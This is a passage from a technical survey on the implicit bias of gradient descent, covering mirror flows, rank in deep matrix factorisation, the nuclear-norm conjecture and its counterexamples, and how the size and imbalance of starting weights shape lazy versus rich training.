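where R is a strictly convex function. By the chain rule, this is a Riemannian gradient flow with K = (∇²R)⁻¹. The total change in ∇R(w) is now a combination of the training inputs. If w reaches an exact fit, this is precisely the condition for w to minimise

D_R(w, w₀) = R(w) − R(w₀) − ∇R(w₀)·(w − w₀)

among all exact fits. With R = ½‖w‖², D_R is half the squared distance from the start, which recovers the result for plain regression.

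*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with w_i = p_i². Here K is diagonal with entries 4w_i, and R = ¼Σ w_i(ln w_i − 1), a form of negative entropy. The i-th entry of ∇R is ¼ ln w_i, so on the data set x = (1, 2), y = 1, ln w₂ changes twice as much as ln w₁. If both coefficients start at 0.001 and w₁ grows by a factor s, then w₂ grows by s², and fitting the data requires 0.001(s + 2s²) = 1. This gives s ≈ 22.1 and a final w of about (0.022, 0.489), without simulating the training.

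Let χ_i be the gradient of the coefficient w_i with respect to the parameters. Li and colleagues call a parametrisation commuting if all the Lie brackets [χ_i, χ_j] are zero. The order of movements along the χ_i then does not matter, so from a given start the parameters depend only on the total movement along each χ_i. They prove that a commuting parametrisation gives a mirror flow with such an R if its Jacobian has full rank and a technical condition holds. This R depends on the parametrisation and the start but not on the loss. Diagonal linear networks are commuting because each coefficient has its own parameters.

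An intrinsic metric does not guarantee a mirror flow from every start, and the model uvx is a counterexample. If v has two entries, the bracket of the gradients of uv₁ and uv₂ leaves u unchanged and rotates v in the direction (−v₂, v₁), so the bracket does not vanish. Li and colleagues prove a converse: if training can reach only as many dimensions of parameter space as there are coefficients, the motion can be a mirror flow from every start only if the brackets vanish. The converse applies to uvx because it has m + 1 parameters and one conservation law, which restricts training to m dimensions, and it has m coefficients.

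It also applies to linear convolutional networks with stride one when the filters share no factor. For the filters (a, b) and (c, d), the bracket of the gradients of ac and ad + bc is (−b, a, −d, c), which is not zero. Such networks have an equation of motion for the end-to-end filter, but in general there is no function R that the final filter minimises. Li and colleagues also rule out a mirror flow for matrix factorisation in general.

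A mirror flow is not the only way to identify the endpoint, however. For uvx with a balanced start, √‖z‖·K⁻¹ is the second derivative of R(z) = ⅔‖z‖^{3/2}, so

d/dt ∇R(z) = −√‖z‖ ∇ℓ(z)

The extra factor is a single number, so the right-hand side is still a combination of the training inputs. An exact fit reached by training therefore still minimises D_R. This gives the endpoint (0.38, 0.31) in the table. Marcotte and colleagues suggest that "warped" mirror flows of this kind could be the next step for deeper networks.

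## Predicting the rank of the solution in matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation has no mirror flow in general, so most predictions of its endpoint start from the singular values instead. The usual test problem is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix, such as a table of film ratings with a row for each user and a column for each film. The observed entries are the training set, the loss is half the sum of squared errors on them, and the unobserved entries are the test set.

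The missing entries can be recovered only if the matrix has some structure, and the usual assumption is low rank. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 degrees of freedom, so a few thousand entries can be enough to determine it. Training the entries of W directly does not use this structure, because the unobserved entries receive no gradient and keep their starting values. In a product W = W_N···W_1, all entries depend on shared weights, so fitting the observed ones also changes the others. The hidden layers in what follows are wide enough for W to have any rank.

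### How fast each singular value moves

From a balanced start, the equation for W multiplies the part of the gradient along u_rv_sᵀ by a sum of N terms. For r = s, each term is σ_r^{2−2/N}. To get the speed of σ_r itself, differentiate W = Σ σ_ru_rv_rᵀ, then multiply by u_rᵀ on the left and v_r on the right. The singular vectors keep unit length, so they can only move perpendicular to themselves, and their motion drops out. This leaves

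dσ_r/dt = −N σ_r^{2−2/N} · u_rᵀ∇ℓ(W)v_r

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), Arora, Hu and colleagues derived this equation for any depth. For the same gradient component, large singular values change faster than small ones, and more so in deeper networks.

These differences in speed accumulate. Suppose two singular values start at 0.001 and the gradient component of the second is always half that of the first. This happens, for instance, when the loss depends on a single linear measurement of W and the singular vectors no longer change.

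| Layers | Speed at 1 divided by speed at 0.01 | Second singular value when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 464 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 0.0038 |

With two layers, the first singular value grows by a factor of 1,000 while the second grows by √1000, about 32. With three layers, σ^{−1/3} starts at 10 for both singular values, and the equation implies that it falls half as fast for the second as for the first. It can fall by at most 10 for the first, so it stays above 5 for the second. The second singular value therefore stays below 1/125 = 0.008 however large the first becomes.

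The solution has low rank if the large components fit the data before the small singular values grow. The equation does not guarantee this, because a small singular value with a persistent gradient will eventually grow.

### Experiments on matrix completion

Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. They trained products of two, three and four layers, each of width 100, from Gaussian weights with standard deviation 0.001. They measured the error as the norm of W − W\* divided by the norm of W\*, where W is the learned matrix and W\* the true one. With enough observed entries, the error came close to zero at every depth. With fewer entries, three and four layers recovered the matrix much more accurately than two. Starting from weights two or four times smaller strengthened the bias of two-layer networks towards low rank, but made no visible difference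 to deeper ones.

They also tracked the singular values during training on a rank-5 matrix with 2,000 observed entries and on 10,000 ratings from MovieLens 100K, a collection of about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. In both cases, adding layers made the singular values change more slowly when small and faster when large, as the equation predicts. The final matrices had a few large singular values and many small ones, and the gap between them was wider in deeper networks.

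### The nuclear-norm conjecture

The nuclear norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values. Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, conjectured that as the initialisation shrinks to zero, training a two-layer factorisation leads to the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm. They assumed that the initialisation has full rank and that training converges to an exact fit in this limit. If true, the conjecture would identify where training ends and connect it to known guarantees, since minimising the nuclear norm provably recovers many low-rank matrices.

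They reported the following results on MovieLens, with ten ratings per user held out for testing:

| Method | Test error | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm | 0.288 | 8,391 |
| Two-layer factorisation, small start | 0.263 | 8,876 |
| Training the matrix directly | 1.000 | 20,912 |

Training the factorisation gave a solution with a nuclear norm much closer to the minimum than direct training did, but still 6% above it. Its test error was also lower than that of the minimum-norm solution. The result supports the conjecture only loosely, although the finite initialisation and step size might explain the gap in the norm.

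Each measurement is the sum of the entrywise products of W with a fixed symmetric matrix A_i. Gunasekar and colleagues proved the conjecture for starts proportional to the identity when the A_i commute. The A_i then share a set of eigenvectors, and W stays diagonal in that basis. Its eigenvalues behave like the coefficients of the diagonal model w_i = p_i², for which starting all the coefficients at the same tiny value leads to the solution with the smallest sum of coefficients.

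Matrix completion rarely meets this condition. For a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix, the measurements of the entries W₁₂ and W₂₂ do not commute. Alternating between such measurements produces new directions of motion, as with the Lie brackets used to count conserved quantities, so the proof no longer applies. Gunasekar and colleagues expected real training to be too smooth to move in those directions. They tested all 15 valid patterns of four observed entries in symmetric 3 × 3 matrices, with ten possible values for each entry. From small initialisations, the nuclear norm was near its minimum in most cases, and the largest deviations were small enough to be numerical errors.

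Arora and colleagues showed that the proof extends to any number of layers, so with commuting measurements, every depth minimises the nuclear norm. But depth clearly mattered in their matrix completion experiments, so the commuting case cannot be representative. With few observed entries, both two- and three-layer networks reached solutions with a larger nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm fit and a lower effective rank, a smooth measure of how many singular values are significant. With many entries, the fits with the smallest nuclear norm and the lowest rank coincide, so those experiments cannot be used to distinguish the two explanations. They suspected that no norm could describe the bias in general.

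### A 2 × 2 problem in which every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed that suspicion with a matrix that has one missing entry. Its first row is (w, 1), where w is unobserved, and its second row is (1, 0). Every exact fit has determinant −1, so its two singular values multiply to 1. Their difference is |w|.

| w | Singular values | Nuclear norm |
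|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.618 and 0.618 | 2.236 |
| 10 | 10.10 and 0.099 | 10.20 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.010 | 100.02 |

Minimising the nuclear norm gives w = 0. Any other norm also grows without limit as |w| does, so minimising it keeps w bounded. But the distance to the nearest rank-one matrix is the smaller singular value, which approaches zero only if |w| goes to infinity. Minimising any norm therefore conflicts with approaching rank one in this problem.

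Suppose training starts from balanced layers whose product has a positive determinant. In a balanced flow no singular value reaches zero in finite time, so the determinant stays positive. If the current matrix has rows (w, b) and (c, e), then w·e > b·c. As the loss approaches zero, b and c approach 1 while e approaches 0, so |w| must grow without limit. At a loss of 0.00005, for example, b and c are at least 0.99 and |e| is at most 0.01, so |w| is above 98.

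This argument holds for any depth of two or more. Under common random initialisations, half of all starts have a positive determinant. Shrinking the initial weights does not change the determinant's sign, so the argument against the norm explanation still applies. The theorem does not cover the other half of starts.

Razin and Cohen's proof that the loss reaches zero covers only two layers whose product starts at αI with 0 < α ≤ 1. In their experiments, gradient descent also drove the loss towards zero at other depths. All runs at first followed the same curve of |w| against the loss, then left it at different points, after which |w| grew less. Greater depth, better balance, smaller step sizes and smaller initialisations all made |w| grow further. It makes sense that balance helps, because an imbalance allows the determinant to change sign.

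The divergence requires the observed zero to be exact. If that entry is 0.01 instead, w = 100 gives an exact fit of rank one. Any exact fit reached from a balanced start with positive determinant then has w of at least 100. Its nuclear norm is therefore also at least 100, although the smallest nuclear norm among exact fits is about 2.

Strictly speaking, the original example does not refute the nuclear-norm conjecture, which applies only when training converges to an exact fit. Here w goes to infinity, so training does not converge.

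### Learning one rank at a time

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample in which training does converge. It analyses symmetric factorisations W = UUᵀ, where U is a square matrix. While U is tiny, the loss gradient hardly differs from its value at zero, so the component of U along an eigenvector of −∇ℓ(0) with eigenvalue μ grows like e^{μt}. The component with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the rest, and W becomes nearly rank one.

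Training then proceeds almost as if W were limited to rank one, until W nears a point where rank-one training would stop. If this point minimises the loss, training ends there. Otherwise W stays near it for a while, the gradient is again almost constant, and W gains a second component along the leading eigenvector of the new −∇ℓ(W). Li and colleagues call the corresponding algorithm greedy low-rank learning, because it increases the rank by one only when the current rank is too low to minimise the loss.

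The stages are easiest to see when all entries are observed. If W starts at αI with a small α, the eigenvalue with target μ rises abruptly and reaches half its final size at about time ln(μ/α)/(2μ). For targets of 1 and 0.5 and α = 10⁻⁶, these times are about 6.9 and 13.1, and W is close to rank one between the two rises.

Li and colleagues' counterexample is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix with the observed entries W₁₃ = 1, W₁₄ = 100 and W₂₃ = 100, along with their mirror images. The rank-one matrix vvᵀ, with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), fits these entries and has a nuclear norm of 20,002, while a rank-two fit has a nuclear norm of only 400. They show that the first stage of training moves along vectors of the form (x, y, x, y), where the only nonzero stopping points are v and −v. Both give vvᵀ, which already fits the data, so training ends there. This holds for every positive semidefinite start with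 some component along the leading eigenvector, in the limit as the start shrinks to zero, so the nuclear-norm conjecture is false as stated.

The proof for the first stage requires the largest eigenvalue of −∇ℓ(0) to be unique and positive. For later stages, the theorem also assumes that W approaches each stopping point with enough of the next leading component. Li and colleagues expected this to hold typically but left the justification to future work. For three or more layers, they analysed only the first stage, starting from matrices proportional to the identity.

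They compared methods on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, observing each pair of mirror-image entries with probability 0.25. Greedy low-rank learning recovered the matrix fully. Nuclear-norm minimisation, an older greedy method and gradient descent from a moderately small start all had difficulty recovering it.

Their analysis also explains why deeper networks can reach a low rank from starting weights of ordinary size. In another experiment, the two largest eigenvalues of −∇ℓ(0) were 6.23 and 5.41. Suppose the gradient stayed constant until the first component of W reached 1. With two layers, the second component would then be α^{1−5.41/6.23} = α^{0.13}. To keep it below 0.01, α would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵, whereas with three layers about 4 × 10⁻⁵ would be enough. In their simulations, deeper factorisations found low-rank solutions from initialisations as large as 10⁻³, though using more than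 three layers brought little further improvement.

### When the prediction fails

A large initialisation weakens the preference for low rank because the singular values have less time to separate. If the two singular values in the first example start at 0.5 instead of 0.001, then with two layers the second is at 0.71 when the first reaches 1. Gunasekar and colleagues likewise found that the preference for a small nuclear norm faded in their 3 × 3 problems when the initialisation had norm 1.

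Exactly equal singular values may never separate. For example, suppose a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has both diagonal entries observed to be 1 and the off-diagonal entry missing. The matrix of all ones fits these observations with rank one. But if training starts from αI, the two singular values always have the same gradient component, and training ends at the identity matrix, which has rank two.

In this problem, a random start does not generally lead to a minimum-rank solution. With W = UUᵀ, the observed diagonal entries of W are the squared lengths of the rows of U, so gradient flow changes the rows' lengths but not the angle between them. If both observed values are 1 and the rows start at 60 degrees, training ends with off-diagonal entries of 0.5 and singular values of 1.5 and 0.5, however small the initial rows are. The angle also stays fixed when the observed values are positive but unequal.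 All these exact fits have the same nuclear norm, so the nuclear-norm conjecture holds here and rank minimisation fails, although neither principle is correct for every data set.

The initial weights can also lack a direction that the solution needs. By the singular-value equation, a singular value that is exactly zero stays zero. If the target is diag(1, 0.5), with all entries observed, and W starts with only its second diagonal entry nonzero, training ends at diag(0, 0.5). This matrix has rank one, but it lacks the larger component and does not fit the data. Random initial weights almost surely contain every direction, though some may be very weak. If the first diagonal entry starts at 10⁻¹² and the second at 10⁻³, a two-layer network learns the second entry before the first, at times of about 6.2 and 13.8.

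Noise in the target raises its rank, so the solution may have low rank only during part of training. Suppose all entries are observed, the target has one component of size 1 and a noise component of size 0.05, and W starts at 0.001 times the identity. In a two-layer network, the main component reaches half its final size at a time of about 3.5 and the noise component at about 39. Stopping between these times gives a nearly rank-one matrix, while training to the end also fits the noise. Earlier results on this low-rank phase assumed that the target was known exactly. *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) studies when the phase persists despite noise in the target.

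Rank minimisation remains a working hypothesis for networks with nonlinear layers. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) proposes that it may be a more useful description than any norm, and extends the experiments to tensors, the higher-dimensional analogues of matrices. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tracks the singular values of weight matrices in image, speech and language networks. The thesis connects their behaviour to memorisation and to grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. These observations concern individual weight matrices, whereas the theorems above concern the product of all the layers.

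## Choosing the size and imbalance of the starting weights

Smaller starting weights strengthened the preference for low rank in matrix factorisation. In a diagonal linear network, one can calculate the effect of the starting weights exactly, because the formula for the solution contains a conserved quantity.

Take coefficients of the form β_i = u_i² − v_i², and start every u_i and v_i at the same value α. The network then outputs zero at first, whatever α is. If g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to β_i, gradient flow gives

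du_i/dt = −2g_iu_i and dv_i/dt = 2g_iv_i

One of the two weights grows at the same relative rate as the other shrinks, so the product u_iv_i keeps its starting value α².

With a single training example x, every g_i is x_i times a number that all the coefficients share. The solutions are therefore u_i = αe^{cx_i/2} and v_i = αe^{−cx_i/2}, with the same c for every coefficient, and

β_i = 2α² sinh(cx_i)

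Fitting the example x = (1, 2), y = 2 requires β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. This condition becomes α²(sinh c + 2 sinh 2c) = 1, which determines c.

| α | Final (β₁, β₂) | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | 1.20 | 0.894 |
| 0.1 | (0.10, 0.95) | 1.05 | 0.957 |
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.995) | 1.005 | 0.995 |

The exact fit with the smallest Euclidean (ℓ2) norm is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the smallest sum of absolute values (ℓ1 norm) is (0, 1). All three runs use the same data and start from the same function, but the solution that training reaches moves from near the first fit to near the second as α shrinks.

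With more examples, arcsinh(β_i/2α²) is still the i-th entry of a combination of the training inputs. The motion is therefore a mirror flow, and an exact fit reached by training minimises

R(β) = Σ_i [β_i arcsinh(β_i/2α²) − √(β_i² + 4α⁴) + 2α²]

*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) credits this function to a 2020 paper by Woodworth and others. For large α, the function is close to Σβ_i²/(4α²), a multiple of the squared ℓ2 norm. For small α, its main term is ln(1/α²)·Σ|β_i|, a multiple of the ℓ1 norm.

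Because of the logarithm, α may have to be extremely small. For the training example x = (1, 1.1) with y = 1.1, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is again (0, 1), but training from α = 0.01 ends near (0.32, 0.71). Reducing β₁ to 0.01 would require an α of about 10⁻¹¹.

### Lazy and rich training

In lazy training, the function-space kernel K hardly changes, so the function changes almost as it would in a linear model with fixed features. In rich training, K changes a lot and the network learns features. Here K is diagonal, with entries 4√(β_i² + 4α⁴). The entry for β₂ rises from 8 to 8.6 in the run with α = 1, and from 0.0008 to almost 4 in the run with α = 0.01.

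*Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) measures the change by the kernel distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices treated as long vectors. This distance depends only on changes in the proportions of K, not its overall size. In these two runs, the distance between the starting and final K is 0.0004 with α = 1 and 0.29 with α = 0.01.

A rich run can end at a solution that a fixed kernel would also give. For example, a two-layer dense linear network with one output and vanishingly small starting weights ends at the same fit as plain regression, even though its kernel changes during training. Azulay and colleagues prove this and propose calling the case "anti-NTK", after the neural tangent kernel, because "rich" suggests a solution that no fixed kernel would give.

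### The same product from unequal layers

α can measure imbalance as well as size, depending on how the model is written. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, recall that ½(u² − v²), started at u = v = α, is equivalent to a product ab started at a = √2·α and b = 0. The product has imbalance a² − b² = 2α², so starting u and v at a larger α makes a and b more imbalanced.

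Azulay and colleagues separate the two effects by giving each coefficient four weights:

β_i = p_iq_i − r_is_i

They start with r_i = p_i and s_i = q_i, so the output is again zero. Gradient flow conserves p_ir_i + q_is_i, which equals p_i² + q_i² at the start, and for a single example

β_i = (p_i² + q_i²) sinh(cx_i), with p_i and q_i at their starting values

This is the earlier formula with p_i² + q_i² in place of 2α². The product p_iq_i does not determine the solution. On the first data set, starting with p = q = 0.01 gives (0.01, 0.995), while starting with p = 1.414 and q = 0.00007 gives (0.39, 0.80), although both products are 0.0001.

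Azulay and colleagues tested this on regression with 1,000 features, of which only five had nonzero coefficients, and 100 noisy examples. Minimising the ℓ1 norm can recover such sparse coefficients from a number of examples proportional to 5·log(1,000), whereas minimising the ℓ2 norm needs a number proportional to 1,000. As the layers' starting weights became more unequal, the test error rose towards that of lazy training, even when the product of those weights was very small. They concluded that balanced starting weights work best.

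Swapping p and q in a diagonal network leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't matter which starts larger. A dense network lacks this symmetry between its layers, so it can matter which layer starts larger.

### The direction of the imbalance

In the model uvx, v is the first layer and u is the second. Kunin and colleagues call a start upstream if λ = u² − ‖v‖² is positive and downstream if it is negative. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights as a factor, so an upstream start makes the first layer learn faster.

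In the earlier runs of this model on a single example, the strongly downstream start only stretched z = uv. Suppose instead that we have enough examples to determine a unique best fit z\* of length 1, and that the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance). Stretching can no longer fit the data unless z already points in the direction of z\*. A downstream run first adjusts the length of z quickly, then turns it slowly.

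Kunin and colleagues solved this model exactly for every λ. In the slow phase of a strongly downstream run, the cosine φ of the angle between z and z\* obeys

dφ/dt = φ(1 − φ²)/|λ|

The first phase ends within a small fraction of one time unit, whereas going from φ = 0.1 to φ = 0.9 takes about 3|λ|, or 300 time units for λ = −100. This run has been described as lazy at first and rich after a delay. A strongly upstream run is lazy throughout, and a balanced run is rich from early on.

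With several hidden units, the result also depends on the layer widths. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, strong imbalance of the same sign in every unit makes training lazy, whether the imbalance is upstream or downstream. If the hidden layer's width is between those of the input and output, a network that narrows from input to output is lazy only with upstream imbalance, and one that widens is lazy only with downstream imbalance. The opposite imbalance gives the delayed kind of training.

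Kunin and colleagues also trace the transition from rich to lazy training when the imbalance matrix is λI, so that every hidden unit has the same λ. Under conditions on the widths, the singular values of the end-to-end map then follow a mirror flow with the function R above, with |λ|/2 in place of 2α². Training thus favours a small sum of singular values when |λ| is small and a small sum of their squares when |λ| is large. The mirror flow identifies the endpoint only if the singular vectors stay fixed, so this result doesn't show that the nuclear-norm conjecture holds for matrix completion.

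### Does imbalance speed up convergence?

When the product z = ab is trained on half the squared error, the loss shrinks at the relative rate 2√(λ² + 4z²), where λ is the imbalance. Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* that this rate never falls below 2|λ|. From a balanced start at z = 0.001, the rate is initially only 0.004, so the loss begins on a plateau. With |λ| = 1, the rate is at least 2 from the beginning.

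In larger networks, the direction of the imbalance matters. For a two-layer linear network with m outputs, trained on inputs that span r dimensions, the imbalance matrix is the outgoing minus the incoming weights, counting only the incoming weights in those r dimensions. Min and colleagues proved that imbalance alone guarantees exponential convergence if this matrix has at least m positive eigenvalues or at least r negative ones. The model uvx has one output and one hidden unit, so an upstream start meets this condition, but a downstream start meets it only if the inputs span one dimension.

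The multipliers of uvx near the solution agree with this. They apply to the whitened data and z\* of length 1 from above.

| λ | Multiplier along z | Multiplier across z | Guaranteed rate for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.02 | 100.01 | 200.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −100 | 100.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last column comes from Min and colleagues' general bound. Each entry is twice the smaller multiplier in its row, because the loss is quadratic in the error.

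These rates are for gradient flow, and finite steps change the comparison. For whitened data, the larger multiplier is also the largest curvature of the loss at the solution, and this curvature limits the step size. With a step size of one divided by that curvature, the upstream start removes nearly all the remaining error in one step, and the balanced start halves the error across z at every step. The downstream start needs about 23,000 steps to reduce the error across z tenfold. An upstream start therefore helps mainly by avoiding the plateau near zero, and its advantage near the solution is much smaller than the first two rows suggest.

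Training can converge quickly without reaching the fit with the smallest norm. In uvx, the part of v perpendicular to all the training inputs receives no gradient and never changes. But u does change, so the corresponding part of the end-to-end map z can grow, even if it starts at zero. Min and colleagues give conditions on the starting weights that keep this part of z at zero throughout training.

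Random weights in a wide hidden layer approximately meet these conditions and are also imbalanced enough for exponential convergence. If the layer has h units and each weight has variance 1/h, Min and colleagues show that the distance from the smallest-norm fit is at most on the order of 1/√h.

### Why ReLU networks can learn features from an upstream start

Azulay and colleagues found that imbalance makes linear networks lazy, while Kunin and colleagues found that it can speed up feature learning in ReLU networks. These findings are compatible because changing the direction of a neuron's input weights can change which inputs activate it in a ReLU network, but not in a linear one.

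A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w and a single outgoing weight a is active on the inputs for which w·x is positive. The gradient for w is proportional to a, and a step of the same length turns a short vector further than a long one. The direction of w therefore changes at a rate proportional to |a|/‖w‖. The three starts below have the same product |a|·‖w‖ = 0.01, so the neuron contributes equally to the output in each.

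| Start | Size of a | Length of w | a² − ‖w‖² | Relative turning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Downstream | 0.01 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |

A linear neuron also turns quickly from an upstream start, but its kernel, a²I + wwᵀ, hardly changes because the large a² term dominates and stays nearly fixed. When a ReLU neuron turns, it becomes active on different examples, which changes the network's kernel even if a stays nearly fixed. The weights need to move only a short distance for this to happen. From a strongly downstream start, the neurons keep their initial directions, and training at first only adjusts how much each contributes. If there are too few neurons to fit the data this way, they turn later, after a delay that grows with the imbalance.

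Kunin and colleagues tested this by training a network of 50 ReLU neurons to imitate a network of three. With two-dimensional inputs and the starting values in the table, neurons with an upstream start lined up with the three target directions, but neurons with a downstream start did not. They then used 100-dimensional inputs and 1,000 training examples, and varied the overall size and imbalance of the starting weights, averaging over 16 random seeds. Large starts gave lazy training, while small upstream starts gave the lowest test loss and the fastest feature learning.

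The exact theory covers only two layers, so the evidence for deeper networks is experimental. Kunin and colleagues divided the first layer's starting weights by a factor. In networks without normalisation layers, they also multiplied the last layer's starting weights by the same factor to keep the initial function unchanged.

- In LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on MNIST digits, changes in the kernel went with changes in which neurons were active more than with large movements of the weights. Adjusting the first and last layers could strengthen or weaken the effect.
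- In a small residual network with 15 × 15 filters, trained on CIFAR10 photographs, smaller starting filters led to smoother final ones. Training and test accuracy stayed similar, so the benefit was to interpretability.
- A fully connected network with three hidden layers of width 64 learned an artificial classification task in which each class expands into symbols through three levels of rules. An upstream start reduced the number of training examples it needed.
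- A one-layer transformer learned modular arithmetic, a task on which grokking is common. Shrinking only the embeddings, under 6% of the parameters, considerably shortened the time to 99% validation accuracy.

The last experiment used five scales for the output and five for the embeddings, with five random starts each and at most 30,000 steps. The models were small, so the results do not show that the same change would help a large one.

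### When the start shrinks to zero

One might expect the details of the start to stop mattering as it shrinks to zero. For diagonal networks with three or more layers, they continue to matter. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization*, fix the direction of the vector of all starting weights and let its length go to zero. They prove that, under mild conditions, training ends at an exact fit that minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm:

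Σ_i (t_i⁺β_i⁺ + t_i⁻β_i⁻)

Here β_i⁺ and β_i⁻ are the positive and negative parts of β_i. The weights t_i⁺ and t_i⁻ are proportional to the time β_i would take to grow from almost zero to ordinary size under a constant positive or negative push, respectively.

For a three-layer coefficient β = abc, the conserved differences a² − c² and b² − c² determine this time. Suppose a and b start at sm and c at zero, where s is the overall scale. Under a push of strength g,

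dc/dt = g(c² + s²m²)

so c becomes large at time π/(2smg). Both weights are then π/(2m), and doubling the starting values of a and b halves the penalty on their coefficient.

This can change which coefficient training selects. In the problem β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, with m = 3 for β₁ and m = 1 for β₂, the penalty is 2·π/6 ≈ 1.05 for the fit (2, 0) and π/2 ≈ 1.57 for (0, 1). Training therefore ends at (2, 0), although the ordinary ℓ1 norm is smaller at (0, 1). Shrinking s further does not change the result. A nonzero c can also make the penalty depend on the coefficient's sign. If a, b and c start in the proportions 1 : 1 : 0.6, the penalty for a negative coefficient is about 2.4 times that for a positive one.

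With two layers, growth is exponential and takes a time of roughly ln(1/s) divided by the growth rate. The starting direction only adds a constant to this time, which becomes negligible by comparison as s shrinks. Zhao and colleagues show that, in this limit, the weights in the norm depend only on how each coefficient is built from its parameters. For example, writing a coefficient as 3ab instead of ab divides its penalty by three.

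Extra layers also bring training closer to the ℓ1 limit when the size of the starting weights is fixed. For β_i = u_i³ − v_i³ with all weights starting at α = 0.01, the gradient-flow formula that Bartolomaeus and Rauhut quote gives about (0.001, 0.999) on the example x = (1, 1.1), y = 1.1. The two-layer network ended at (0.32, 0.71) from the same α. However, extra layers also lengthen the plateau when the starting weights are small.

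### Finite and random steps

Gradient descent with step size η multiplies u_i by 1 − 2ηg_i and v_i by 1 + 2ηg_i. Each step therefore multiplies their product by

1 − 4η²g_i²

The quantity that selects the solution now shrinks during training instead of staying constant, as if the starting weights had been smaller. In the first example, with α = 0.01, η = 0.01 and half the squared error as the loss, the product u₂v₂ falls by a little over a quarter during training, and u₁v₁ falls by less than a tenth.

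Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove a general version for diagonal networks of any depth whose layers start equal. If the steps are small enough but do not shrink to zero, training converges to an exact fit. This fit minimises the same kind of distance as under gradient flow, but from a perturbed starting point. Their bound on the perturbation is proportional to the largest step size. Earlier work on deep diagonal networks had required exponentially small steps.

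They extend the analysis to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a random batch of examples, and also relate its limit to a weighted ℓ1 norm. For two layers, the formula for one step still holds if g_i is computed from the batch. The average of g_i² is at least the square of the average of g_i, so noise in the gradient tends to shrink the product further and push training towards sparse solutions.

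### Choosing a start in practice

Standard initialisation can make a network start downstream unintentionally. In the earlier example of Kaiming initialisation, with 100 ReLU neurons feeding ten outputs, each neuron's incoming weights start with about ten times the squared norm of its outgoing weights. Dividing the incoming weights and multiplying the outgoing weights by 1.78 balances them without changing the function, provided any biases start at zero. A larger factor would make the network start upstream.

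| Aim | Starting weights | Sign that the choice has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coefficients in a diagonal network | Small and equal across layers | Many moderate coefficients remain: the weights were too large or too unequal. The loss stays flat for a long time: they were too small. |
| The smallest-norm fit in a dense linear network | Very small, or a wide hidden layer with variance 1/width | The end-to-end map has a sizeable part perpendicular to the training inputs. |
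| Fast convergence in a linear network with one output | Larger outgoing than incoming weights | The loss drops quickly, then creeps down while W slowly turns: the imbalance has the wrong sign. |
| Fast feature learning in a ReLU network | Small overall, with a smaller first layer and a larger last layer | The loss falls while the same neurons stay active on the same examples: training is lazy. The loss oscillates: the last layer is too large for the step size. |

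Lazy and rich training can both fit the training data, so the loss curve alone is often not enough to tell them apart. A low-compute way to distinguish them in a ReLU network is to record which neurons are active on a fixed set of examples, before training and at a few points during it.

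## Predicting what convolutional classifiers with full-width filters learn

In regression, the weights settle at finite values, so the solution depends partly on their initial values. In classification with separable data, the weights grow without limit, and in many cases the effect of their initial values eventually fades. The architecture then largely determines the solution, and convolutional networks learn quite different classifiers from dense ones.

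### Margins and directions

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, predicts the sign of β·x. The data are separable if some β classifies every example correctly, meaning y_iβ·x_i > 0 for all i. Scaling up such a β drives the exponential loss Σ exp(−y_iβ·x_i) towards zero without changing any prediction, so only the direction that β approaches during training matters.

The margin of β is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, which equals the smallest y_iβ·x_i divided by ‖β‖. Maximising it is equivalent to finding the shortest β with y_iβ·x_i ≥ 1 for every i. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) starts from a 2017 result by Soudry and others that gradient descent on a plain linear classifier approaches the max-margin direction from any initialisation.

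This happens because of the exponential in the loss. If y_iβ·x_i is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the first counts about 22,000 times as much in the gradient. Late in training, the gradient is almost entirely a combination of the nearest examples, the support vectors, and β lines up with that combination. This alignment is the condition for β to have the largest margin.

Measuring the size of β by something other than its Euclidean length gives a different max-margin classifier, and changing the architecture can change the measure.

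### Alignment in dense networks

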